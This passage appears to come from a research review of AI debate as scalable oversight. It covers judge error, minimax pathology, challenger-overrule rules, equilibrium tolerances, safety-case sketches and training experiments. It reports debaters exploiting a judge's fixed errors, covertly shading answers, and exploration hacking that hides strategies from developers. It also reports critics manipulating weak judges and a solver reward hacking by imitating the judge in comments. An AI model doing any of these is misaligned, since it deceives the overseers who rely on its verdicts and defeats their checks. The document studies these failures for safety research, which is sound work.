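Suppose the judge gets 0.1% of leaf questions wrong in a 20-level halving debate, which has about a million leaves. Suppose also that the errors are fresh, meaning the judge's answer is a new random draw each time a question is asked. The debate ends at one leaf, so the verdict is wrong with probability 0.001, and neither player can change that probability.

If the errors are fixed, the judge always gets the same 1,000 or so leaves wrong. The probability of a wrong judgment is still 0.001 as long as neither player knows which leaves they are. But a lying defender who knows them can choose the step at which its account of the program goes wrong, and a challenger who knows them and attacks a true claim can choose which half to dispute at every level. Either player can reach any of the million steps this way, so one suitable mistake by the judge is enough (own arithmetic).

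A debater can steer towards one of the judge's errors without seeing all the way down from the top of the tree. The last ten levels contain 1,024 leaves, and there is a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. With 12 levels, the chance is 98%. Training can also lead a debater to these errors without any planning. If its debates end at random leaves, it benefits from a wrong verdict about once in 1,000 debates, and training then rewards the choices that led there (own arithmetic). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in research done by AI systems, where optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

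Most human errors are partly random and partly systematic. The stochastic oracle in doubly-efficient debate has both kinds of error, because its answers vary at random but with fixed probabilities. Taking a majority vote of more people removes the random error, but if most people get a question wrong, it makes the wrong answer almost certain. If 10% of people get a question wrong, a majority vote of five people is wrong less than 1% of the time. If 60% get it wrong, a majority vote of 101 people is wrong 98% of the time (own arithmetic).

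Small systematic errors can also come from a debater. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can shade its answers within the small errors that doubly-efficient debate tolerates in stated probabilities, and still win with a true claim. In their example, the judge can learn something from the shading about a hidden question unrelated to the debate. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the opponent look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This gives the verifier more work and limits only the kind of shading they studied.

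### When both players know the judge's mistakes

An honest player who knows the judge's weaknesses can try to avoid them. This hardly helps in the halving game, because the challenger alone chooses the branch. In a debate over a circuit of AND and OR gates, the players take turns choosing, so each can block some of the other's routes.

Computer scientists came across this situation around 1980 in programs that play board games. Such a program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. It then works backwards using minimax, which assumes each player always picks the best option for itself. Two debaters who knew all the judge's verdicts in advance would play the same way, so the result of their debate would be the minimax value of those verdicts, whether or not the verdicts were correct.

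According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal found in a simple mathematical model that values worked out by minimax were slightly less trustworthy than the original estimates. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, independently proved that there are infinitely many game trees on which deeper search makes decisions more and more random, unless it reaches the end of the game. Both results contradicted researchers' assumption that looking further ahead improves a program's decisions. Nau's proof assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent and follow the same distribution. As the search gets deeper, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same value, which forces the program to choose at random.

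A short calculation shows how small errors grow in such trees. Take a game in which every position offers two moves, and let w be the chance that the player about to move can force a win. This player is lost only if both moves lead to positions where the opponent can force a win, which happens with probability w². One level further up the tree, the chance is therefore

w′ = 1 − w².

The chance stays the same from level to level only if w = 1 − w², which gives w = 0.618. Near this point, the slope of the formula is −2w, or about −1.24, so a small deviation grows by about 24% at each level. It also switches sides each time, because the players alternate. If w is 0.628 at the leaves, it is 0.70 after 10 levels and 0.98 after 20. If w starts at 0.608, it falls to 0.07 after 20 levels (own arithmetic). So if the judge's fixed verdicts favour one side by one percentage point, and both debaters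 know them, that side wins almost every 20-level debate in a tree of this kind.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, puts the same threshold at 0.382 from the point of view of the player who moves last. Above it, that player's chance of a forced win approaches 1 as the game gets longer, and below it the chance approaches 0.

Errors that favour neither side also grow with each level. A wrong value at one position changes the result a level higher only if the other option is a winning position for the opponent, which has a probability of 0.618. Each position has two options, so the error rate is multiplied by about 2 × 0.618, again 1.24, at each level. The table shows how often a debate reaches the wrong result if 0.1% of leaf verdicts are wrong and the players make no mistakes (own arithmetic).

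| Levels | Fresh errors | Fixed and known errors, players take turns choosing | Fixed and known errors, a lying challenger chooses every branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 64% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 6% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 31% | nearly 100% |

The third column assumes a balanced tree with w = 0.618 and errors scattered at random among the leaves. The last column is for a true claim in a halving debate, where one wrongly rejected leaf is enough to get the claim rejected.

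Greater depth also helps by giving the judge smaller questions. An extra level is worthwhile only if it reduces the judge's error rate by more than 19% when the players take turns, or by more than half when the challenger chooses every branch (own arithmetic). *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports a similar result by Judea Pearl, that in one class of games the error has to fall by more than 50% with each extra level of search to keep decisions from getting worse.

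### Which trees are safe

In chess and draughts, deeper search does make programs play better, so something about these games must counteract the effect. Nau looked for the cause by comparing two simple games. In the first, invented by Pearl, every square of a board contains a random 0 or 1. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away until one square is left, and its number decides the winner. The program judged a position by counting the 1s left on the board.

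With 14 moves to go, and one winning and one losing move to choose from, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 60% of the time. A program that looked 12 moves ahead chose correctly only 50% of the time, the same as chance. Looking 13 moves ahead always gave the right choice, because no estimates were needed. The count of 1s was a much better guide near the end of the game than at the start, so the 12-move program had better estimates than the one-move program but still chose worse. This suggests that the smaller questions at the bottom of a debate tree may not make up for the extra levels, although people often expect them to.

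The second game has the same board and rules, but its squares aren't independent. Nau gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and a square counted as a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring positions therefore tend to be strong or weak together, as in chess, where one move rarely changes a position completely. With 14 moves to go, the program chose correctly 88% of the time when looking one move ahead and 98% when looking 12 moves ahead.

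The difference persists when players have more options. In seven-move games with five options per move, looking five moves ahead instead of one lowered the share of correct choices in Pearl's game from 59% to 54%, as Nau found in 1983. In the game with related positions, looking five moves ahead raised it from 97% to almost 100%.

Other changes also remove the effect. Pearl showed that it disappears if some lines of play end early, at random points throughout the tree. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, also attributed it to all wins occurring at the same depth, and found that an evaluation that recognises forced wins avoids it. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) uses a model in which positions have a range of values instead of only "won" and "lost". Combined with a suitable model of the errors, this is enough to make deeper search beneficial. Nau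 also tried replacing minimax with a rule that combines the estimates as probabilities. This avoided the effect in Pearl's game, although a player using the rule won only slightly more of the 3,200 games than its minimax opponent.

In some debates, a true claim has many good reasons behind it, so an honest player who expects a wrong verdict on one can continue with another, much as a chess player in a strong position usually has several good moves. A debate can also end early when the judge can settle a claim at a glance.

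The halving game has neither feature. All its leaves lie at the same depth. When the top claim is true, all the leaves are true too, so their values are as closely related as they can be. But related values help only a player who has alternatives, and the honest defender has none, because the defender needs every leaf and can't choose which one the judge sees.

It also matters whether the judge's mistakes cluster. If they come in blocks of 1,000 neighbouring leaves, about 37% of million-leaf trees would contain no mistakes at an overall error rate of 0.1% (own arithmetic). A judge with one blind spot would then be reliable on most subjects, but debaters who could choose the subject would soon find the blind spot.

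### What the safety case assumes about people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on the distinction between the two kinds of error. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe enough to do research inside an AI company. A model that simulates human judgement decides most of the debates. Since random errors should average out over training, Buhl and her co-authors worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. Their argument requires two limits:

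- People's judgements must have only a limited systematic error compared with reality.
- The simulated judgements must have only a limited systematic error compared with those of real people.

For the first, they suggest trial debates. In a subject like mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the right answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where no answers are available, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable, though the table above suggests that the amount depends heavily on the depth and shape of the tree.

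The second limit could fail if the simulating model deliberately misrepresented human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and her co-authors would test whether the model is capable of such deception, but they don't know whether this argument would hold for very capable judge models. Even without deception, a simulation that always gives its most likely answer repeats the same errors every time, including on questions where real people would disagree with each other.

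The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements, partly because it expects people to be less biased about AI research. It also assumes that any errors left after training have the worst possible consequences, since nobody can tell where the judges fail. It describes good human input as one of the most challenging parts of the argument.

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people check AI systems. They found that the people had knowledge the models lacked, which probably contributed to the good results. This advantage shrinks as models improve. In a comment on a related post, Roger Dearnaley argued that researchers need a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, ill or rushed, and many of these are close to random, but manipulation produces errors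 in a direction that AI systems will be able to predict.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on an online forum, recommends borrowing signal detection theory from psychology. The theory measures separately how well a judge tells true claims from false ones and how readily the judge calls a claim true. This would be useful in a debate because a lying defender benefits from a judge who accepts too many claims, and a lying challenger from one who rejects too many. An overall error rate doesn't show which side benefits.

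### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

The safety case sketch suggests that debaters could block questions that people are likely to get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) turns this idea into a set of rules. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. A debate should then reach a safe answer wherever the mistakes are.

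His rules let the challenger overrule the judge on some questions. The challenger chooses a classifier, a procedure that marks no more than the permitted share of questions as rejected. Whenever a rejected question reaches the judge, the challenger may replace the judge's answer with any other.

If a false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, the challenger can reject exactly those answers and supply the right ones. But a dishonest challenger can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so the defender of a true claim needs an argument that still holds when any small set of answers is changed. Irving concludes that if both sides have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when there is an argument robust to the permitted share of errors. The judge's real mistakes remain when a dishonest challenger overrules other answers, so an honest argument may have to withstand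 twice that share (own arithmetic).

Many arguments aren't this robust. Suppose the challenger may overrule 0.1% of the leaves in a tree. In the halving game, reversing one leaf defeats a true claim, so the claim is safe only in trees of up to nine levels, where one leaf is more than 0.1% of the total. If every claim instead rests on a majority of three true subclaims, the challenger has to reverse two of the three at every level, and the claim is safe up to 17 levels (own arithmetic).

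Li and colleagues also let the challenger object that a single split is too sensitive. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. A defender who says that 50 of them do loses at once, because one bad paper would change the result. If the defender says that two thirds do, the challenger picks one of these papers at random, and has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one if the main claim is false. This rule helps a challenger who can't find the flaw, but it doesn't correct the judge, because Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers as the truth. Robustness at each split also doesn't ensure robustness overall. If each claim has many subclaims and two thirds of them support it, reversing a sixth of all the subclaims at every level is enough to change the result. After four levels, that is less than 0.1% of the leaves (own arithmetic).

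A full list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving borrows the saved copies used in cross-examination. He calls the copy of the challenger Cliff:

1. The debate starts with a question, and the system saves a copy of the challenger.
2. Anyone can ask the copy whether it rejects a given question, and the system resets it after each answer.
3. The system asks the copy about a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.
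4. The two players hold the debate, and the challenger may set the answer to any question that the copy rejects.

The check in step 3 requires many questions if the limit is strict. Distinguishing a copy that rejects 0.1% of questions from one that rejects 0.2% takes a sample of about 30,000 (own arithmetic). That may be acceptable, because the questions go to an AI system rather than to people. A harder problem is how the copy can work out in advance which of the judge's answers to distrust throughout the tree. Irving considers having it do this gradually as the debate moves down, but different parts of the tree can ask the same questions, and he doesn't know how to divide the permitted rejections among them. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds if the debaters have limited computing power.

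### A small share of which questions?

The permitted share means little unless the questions it covers are specified. Irving considers measuring it over either a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally answer, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge.

The questions that trained debaters ask (the induced distribution) can be very different from those that come up in ordinary life (the natural distribution). Debaters might learn to ask strange questions that people rarely face otherwise. People could then be right about 99.9% of ordinary questions and wrong about most of those in the debate. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. For either distribution, it is still an assumption that people are wrong about only a small share of the questions.

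Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could choose the share or confirm it by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers. He also doubted that many arguments would be robust enough. In his analogy, the judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the challenger could overrule the judge's answers to all of them. The defender would then win only if it could prove the answer without the judge.

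The same thing could happen in an ordinary debate. If the rule counts a billion equally likely questions, a limit of 0.1% allows a million rejections, about enough to cover every leaf of a 20-level halving debate (own arithmetic). Wei Dai's objection assumes that the challenger chooses what to reject after seeing the top question. This is true of Irving's version with the saved copy, because the system saves the copy after the question is set. Counting only questions that come up in debates on similar subjects would make the limit tighter, but developers would then need to know how often people are wrong about those questions.

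In reply, Irving suggested two ways to set the share. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and compare these with the usual answers. This requires knowing the distribution, which he concedes is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise the share until the system stops making progress on the task they need it for, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", because it would show how much human error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

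## How close to perfect play must training bring the debaters?

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a debate protocol can produce honest answers only if training finds the strategies the protocol rewards. Training improves a model in small steps and slows as the remaining gains get smaller, so it reaches an approximate equilibrium at best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how close to exact the equilibrium must be in prover-estimator debate. The answer depends on the depth d and the stability ρ, the factor by which errors can grow from subclaims to the claim they support.

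### The tolerance in Theorem 6.2

For a target error κ, Theorem 6.2 shows that the prover answers less than a fraction 5κ of the top-level questions wrongly if neither player could gain as much as κ/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy.

With κ = 0.01, the limit on wrong answers is 5%. For a 20-level debate, the tolerance is then about 0.0014 if ρ is 1.1 and 2 millionths if ρ is 1.5. For the halving game, where ρ is 2, it is about 5 billionths (own arithmetic). These tolerances are amounts of reward, on a scale where a prover gains 1 by exposing a completely wrong estimate at the bottom level.

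At any depth, the tolerance is κ times the reward a truthful prover is guaranteed, so training has to be accurate to within 1% of that reward. Deep debates are harder because the guaranteed reward shrinks with every level, while the amounts at stake at the bottom stay the same.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Training that misses the tolerance may still produce a truthful prover, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

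The proof compares the trained prover's reward with the reward a truthful prover would get. Let R = 1/ρ^(d+1) be the guaranteed reward, w the share of top-level questions the trained prover answers wrongly, and α the most either player could still gain.

- Some estimator would hold the trained prover to (1 − w)R plus a slack of κR. The trained estimator may do worse than this one by up to α, so the trained prover earns at most (1 − w)R + κR + α.
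- A truthful prover would earn at least (1 − 2κ)R. The loss of 2κR covers questions for which it has no stable argument or can't answer every subclaim.

Since the trained prover could gain at most α by becoming truthful, the second amount can exceed the first by at most α. This gives

w ≤ 3κ + 2α/R.

If α is below κR, then w is below 5κ. Imperfect training contributes 2κ to this bound, κ for each player. The estimator's slack contributes another κ, and questions without a suitable argument contribute the remaining 2κ.

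The same formula also limits the share of wrong answers when training misses the tolerance. Suppose κ is still 0.01, but a player could gain up to 0.01 by changing strategy. For 20 levels and a stability of 1.1, the limit rises from 5% to 18%. For a stability of 1.5, it rises far above 100%, so it no longer constrains the error rate. The table shows the deepest debate for which the limit stays below 10% (own arithmetic).

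| Most a player could still gain (α) | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 levels | 2 levels | none |
| 0.001 | 36 levels | 7 levels | 4 levels |
| 0.0001 | 60 levels | 13 levels | 7 levels |
| 0.00001 | 84 levels | 19 levels | 10 levels |

Making training ten times more accurate allows 24 more levels at a stability of 1.1, but only about six more at 1.5 and three at 2.

The theorem also restricts which questions the debates may be about. The prover must have a stable argument for all but a share κ/ρ^(d+1) of them, and the same limit applies to the share of questions where it can't answer every subclaim. For 20 levels and a stability of 1.5, each limit is two questions in a million. The limits are this strict because a prover could lose far more on one bad question than it gains on a good one. If the prover recognised the bad questions, it could call every estimate on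 them "about right", which carries no penalty under the rules, and each limit could then be loosened to κ (own arithmetic).

### Why the estimator gets more updates

The theorem is about a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits to its strategy first. A truthful prover can safely go first because it earns its guaranteed reward against every estimator. The estimator has to go second because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by querying the prover many times, which works only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

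They therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The prover then learns only from debates in which the estimator is close to its best response.

If the estimator lags behind, a prover can gain by lying. In the earlier example of a flaw hidden among ten subclaims, suppose the estimator correctly gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, but still treats the subclaims as independent. Together they then imply a probability of 35% for the main claim, so a prover that called zero too low would gain 0.35 times that level's weight for an obfuscated argument. After more training, the estimator's probabilities would reflect that exactly one subclaim is false, and this gain would disappear (own arithmetic).

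Adversarial debate may also be the wrong way to learn some things. Lechner and colleagues found problems for which a different way of learning from a judge works best. Efficient learning algorithms exist for some games inspired by debate, even with exponentially many strategies, and Li and colleagues cite work from 2023 on finding the equilibrium of such games. But nobody has shown that the usual methods for training language models come close enough to an equilibrium of prover-estimator debate.

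### How often training sees a useful signal

Training can teach a debater to avoid a lie only if some of the training debates penalize the lie. When the challenger in an ordinary recursive debate chooses subclaims at random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to catch a single hidden flaw in about one debate in q^d, where d is the number of levels. With their protocol, they expect a useful signal after about ρ^d debates. If every claim rests on a majority vote of three true subclaims, q is 3 and ρ is 1.5. With 20 levels, q^d is about 3.5 billion and ρ^d is about 3,300 (own arithmetic).

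The lower figure is optimistic if chance makes scores vary a lot. In an ordinary recursive debate with a well-hidden flaw, the liar wins almost every time, so a single loss stands out. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's uncertainty makes scores vary even when neither debater has an advantage, as with the flaw hidden among ten subclaims.

If this random variation stays the same size as debates get deeper, the number of debates needed grows with the square of ρ^d. In the example with three subclaims, that is about 11 million debates, far fewer than 3.5 billion. But the advantage disappears when ρ exceeds the square root of q. With twelve subclaims, ρ = 4 and six levels, the stable protocol would need about 17 million debates, compared with about 3 million for random choices (own arithmetic).

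Random variation also makes it harder to check whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the prover's average reward, which should be close to R if the prover is truthful. To tell a prover that is always right from one that is wrong 5% of the time, developers have to measure this average to within about 5% of R. If debates have 20 levels and chance typically shifts the score of one debate by 0.1, this takes about 220 debates at a stability of 1.1 but about 100 million at a stability of 1.5 (own arithmetic). The check also requires a well-trained estimator, because a prover can earn a high reward without being truthful if the estimator is bad.

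### What a safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows why an approximate equilibrium matters outside theory. A developer who wanted to rely on debate training would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
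3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable outcomes where the developer uses it.

A result like Theorem 6.2 could support the second claim. The first claim is harder to support because the theorem requires a global equilibrium, where neither small nor large changes help either player. Training usually shows only that the players have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. A developer can recognise a local equilibrium when further training brings little improvement.

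Buhl and her co-authors call their evidence for the step from local to global weak. Algorithms can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debate between language models isn't such a game. They also warn that a system may have to turn knowledge learned from many examples into very large argument trees. If these trees are also deep, the tolerance in Theorem 6.2 becomes smaller.

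Buhl and her co-authors worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, in order to keep it hidden from people. Both players could then appear to have stopped improving even though a much better strategy exists. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, Buhl and her co-authors would count this as evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking. Their sketch lists several other ideas, but they don't yet know a robust method.

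The fourth claim limits the sketch to low-stakes uses, in which a few bad decisions can do little damage. The proposed system does AI research in an offline data centre. It works for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it survives several debates about whether it is true, and they keep training the system on debates about its answers and actions.

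The sketch assumes that sabotaging the research would take some minimum number of bad actions. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and sabotage takes 100 bad ones. If errors are spread evenly, an error rate of 5% gives about 50 bad actions per run, which is too few for sabotage. But a system that behaved perfectly in 19 runs and badly throughout the twentieth would have the same average error rate (own arithmetic). Theorem 6.2 limits only the average, so the developer would need separate evidence that errors don't cluster. Buhl and her co-authors conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

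### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train both roles of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long, and made each debate about whether a proposed answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. More capable models judged the claims at the bottom of the tree by majority vote over several checks.

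The training schedule followed the leader-follower idea. It updated the estimator in each of up to 100 iterations and the prover in every fifth, which works out to at most 20 prover updates.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

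Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in equilibrium even if ordinary training can't find that equilibrium. They think the failure is structural, not just a result of small models. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations well, because a prover that can't write relevant subclaims would fail under almost any rules.

The tiny rewards of deep debates don't explain the failure either. In the original protocol, if the estimator gives a true claim a 50% chance at the bottom level, a prover who knows the answer can gain 0.5 (own arithmetic). The prover only needed to find a relevant claim and say that the estimate was too low.

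Guan and Hou also used different rewards from those in the theory. They trained the estimator to minimise the squared difference between its probabilities and the verdicts of the more capable models, whereas the theory penalises the estimator for the prover's gains. The prover's reward depended on these verdicts too. This is a reasonable way to start training, but it works only for questions that a more capable model can already answer.

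To save computation, Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow, and the sample debate reached its last claim at the second level. They didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment shows that prover-estimator debate is hard to get started with small models, but it doesn't test Theorem 6.2, because the players never came close to an equilibrium and the decompositions weren't stable.

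### Training with a critic on mathematics

Other researchers have had more success with a simpler game, in which one model proposes a solution to a math problem, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. The players don't split the solution into subclaims or follow one branch, so the judge sees the whole exchange. Because these problems have known answers, researchers can measure whether training makes the solutions better or only more convincing.

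A research update published in July 2026 reports one set of such experiments. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the weaker of the two judges was a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The researchers compared two-turn and four-turn debates with two kinds of training that had no critic, one in which the judge rewarded solutions directly and one in which the reward came from the known answers.

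Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than the judge alone but worse than training on the known answers. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods gave similar results. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods is only suggestive.

At the same time, the critic learned to manipulate the judge. In the four-turn debates with the weaker judge, the verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic often agreed with a solution at first and then attacked it harshly in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers blame rules that reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word.

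Solutions improved even as the verdicts got worse, which fits the earlier argument that training needs a payoff gap rather than a majority of correct verdicts.

In these experiments, each training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a small run of 100 steps gave a debater about 51,000 practice debates for about $250. At the same price per debate, the 11 million debates in the example with three subclaims would cost about $54,000 (own arithmetic), and each 20-level debate would probably cost more. The update doesn't test Theorem 6.2, because its debates had at most four turns and no argument tree.

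A month later, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reported a clearer success at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward, and reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on competition-style problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight votes on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

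Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
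|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate with one critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. The peak values come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues caution that their statistics overstate the certainty because several attempts at the same problem are treated as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. In subjects without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

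The critic had a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early experiments without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as this makes the answers better. But they are uneasy about critiques that rely on capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. A word limit that prevents such tricks may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

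A reply from the solver made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, a critique followed by a reply worked better than a critique alone, which worked better than no critique. These exchanges had at most three turns and no subclaims, so they have no d or ρ to put into Theorem 6.2.

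Kenton and colleagues report that debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, which supports the idea that the critic must keep adapting. They also mention a study, though, that imitated training by choosing the best of several samples and found little benefit from optimising the critic. When the team trained a critic separately, using known answers, it soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It took much longer to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, which suggests that a good strategy can be within a model's ability and still take a long time to learn.

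Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the players had stopped improving, by matching each one against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. A stable win rate wouldn't show that they had stopped, because both players could be getting better at the same pace. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%, with no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

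This is evidence of a local equilibrium, since every opponent came from the same training run and was only 5% of the run away from the current model. It doesn't show how much a very different critic could gain. To estimate α, the researchers would have to freeze the final solver and train new critics against it until none could lower its reward any further, then freeze the final critic and train new solvers against it in the same way.

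## Do more rounds make debates more accurate in experiments?

Researchers call a debate "deeper" when it has either more rounds or more levels. Adding rounds lets the players say more about the same claim before the judge decides. Adding levels means they split the claim again and continue with one of its parts. Only adding levels is recursion, and the error formulas for a tree of depth d apply only to levels.

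Nearly all the experiments have varied the number of rounds, and adding a round is different from adding a level of recursion. In the debate about the million-step program, an extra round might let the defender answer an objection to the final state. The judge would have more to read, but would still be deciding whether the program ends in that state. An extra level would replace this question with one that covers half as many steps. A player can often answer a bad argument in the next round, whereas choosing the wrong branch may lose a recursive debate. More rounds could therefore make debates more accurate even if more levels made them less accurate.

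### Early experiments with short debates

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou later used. They tried one-turn and two-turn debates, and Kenton and colleagues report that neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Later experiments got better results by changing who argued and what the judge could see. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debates between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models did help, and that they helped more when the debaters were selected for more persuasive arguments. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako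 and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the advantage probably came from showing the judge new evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

Kenton led another study in 2024 in which judges mostly had the same information as the debaters. Judges who saw a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. That year, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by having them argue against themselves, which made judges more accurate. In all of this work, the judge's information and the debaters' skill seem to have mattered more than the number of turns.

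In the newer experiments, the first debater usually produces its own solution to a problem instead of defending an assigned answer. Some researchers measure whether debate selects better solutions as well as whether the judge gives better verdicts. In some of the reinforcement-learning studies, the judge's verdicts got worse while the solutions improved.

Some recent work still keeps the number of rounds fixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged three-round debates about unfamiliar scientific topics, with at most 100 words per turn. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate, while consultancy brought no improvement. With AI judges, three rounds raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The experiment can't show which of the three rounds caused these changes.

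The researchers also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts after the debate, which adds another kind of round. When all the judges on a panel were alike, a lone judge who started out right gave up that belief more often than a lone judge who started out wrong corrected theirs, even when the judge who started out right was more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. More discussion can therefore spread a mistake when the participants are likely to share it.

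### Selecting the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied the number of rounds more directly in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). This is the study of selected samples that Kenton and colleagues cite. It compared three formats:

- The judge sees only a proposed solution.
- The judge also sees a critique of the solution.
- The judge also sees the proposer's reply to the critique.

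The experiment imitated training without changing any model. Training makes a debater produce winning arguments more often. The researchers instead sampled many arguments and gave more weight to those the judge favoured. If a pool contains N solutions, ranked from 1 for the judge's least favourite to N for its favourite, then drawing n at random and keeping the best one selects the solution of rank r with probability

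(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above r, and the second is the chance that everything drawn ranks below it. With a pool of 50 and one draw, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance, and there is a 65% chance that one of its top five is selected (own arithmetic). More draws therefore raise accuracy if the judge favours correct solutions and lower it if the judge favours solutions that only look right.

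The same method can strengthen the critic. For each solution, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of it, then compared the solutions. This follows the order of play, because a good solution has to survive a good critique.

The main experiment used 28 questions from three sources. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, miniF2F-Lean requires formal proofs that a computer can check, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and replies, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model that had to answer with a single word. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in at most 60% of its attempts, to leave room for improvement.

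Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval kept rising, so the selection was favoring answers that the judge wrongly approved. Adding a critique reduced this effect on both the programming problems and the formal proofs.

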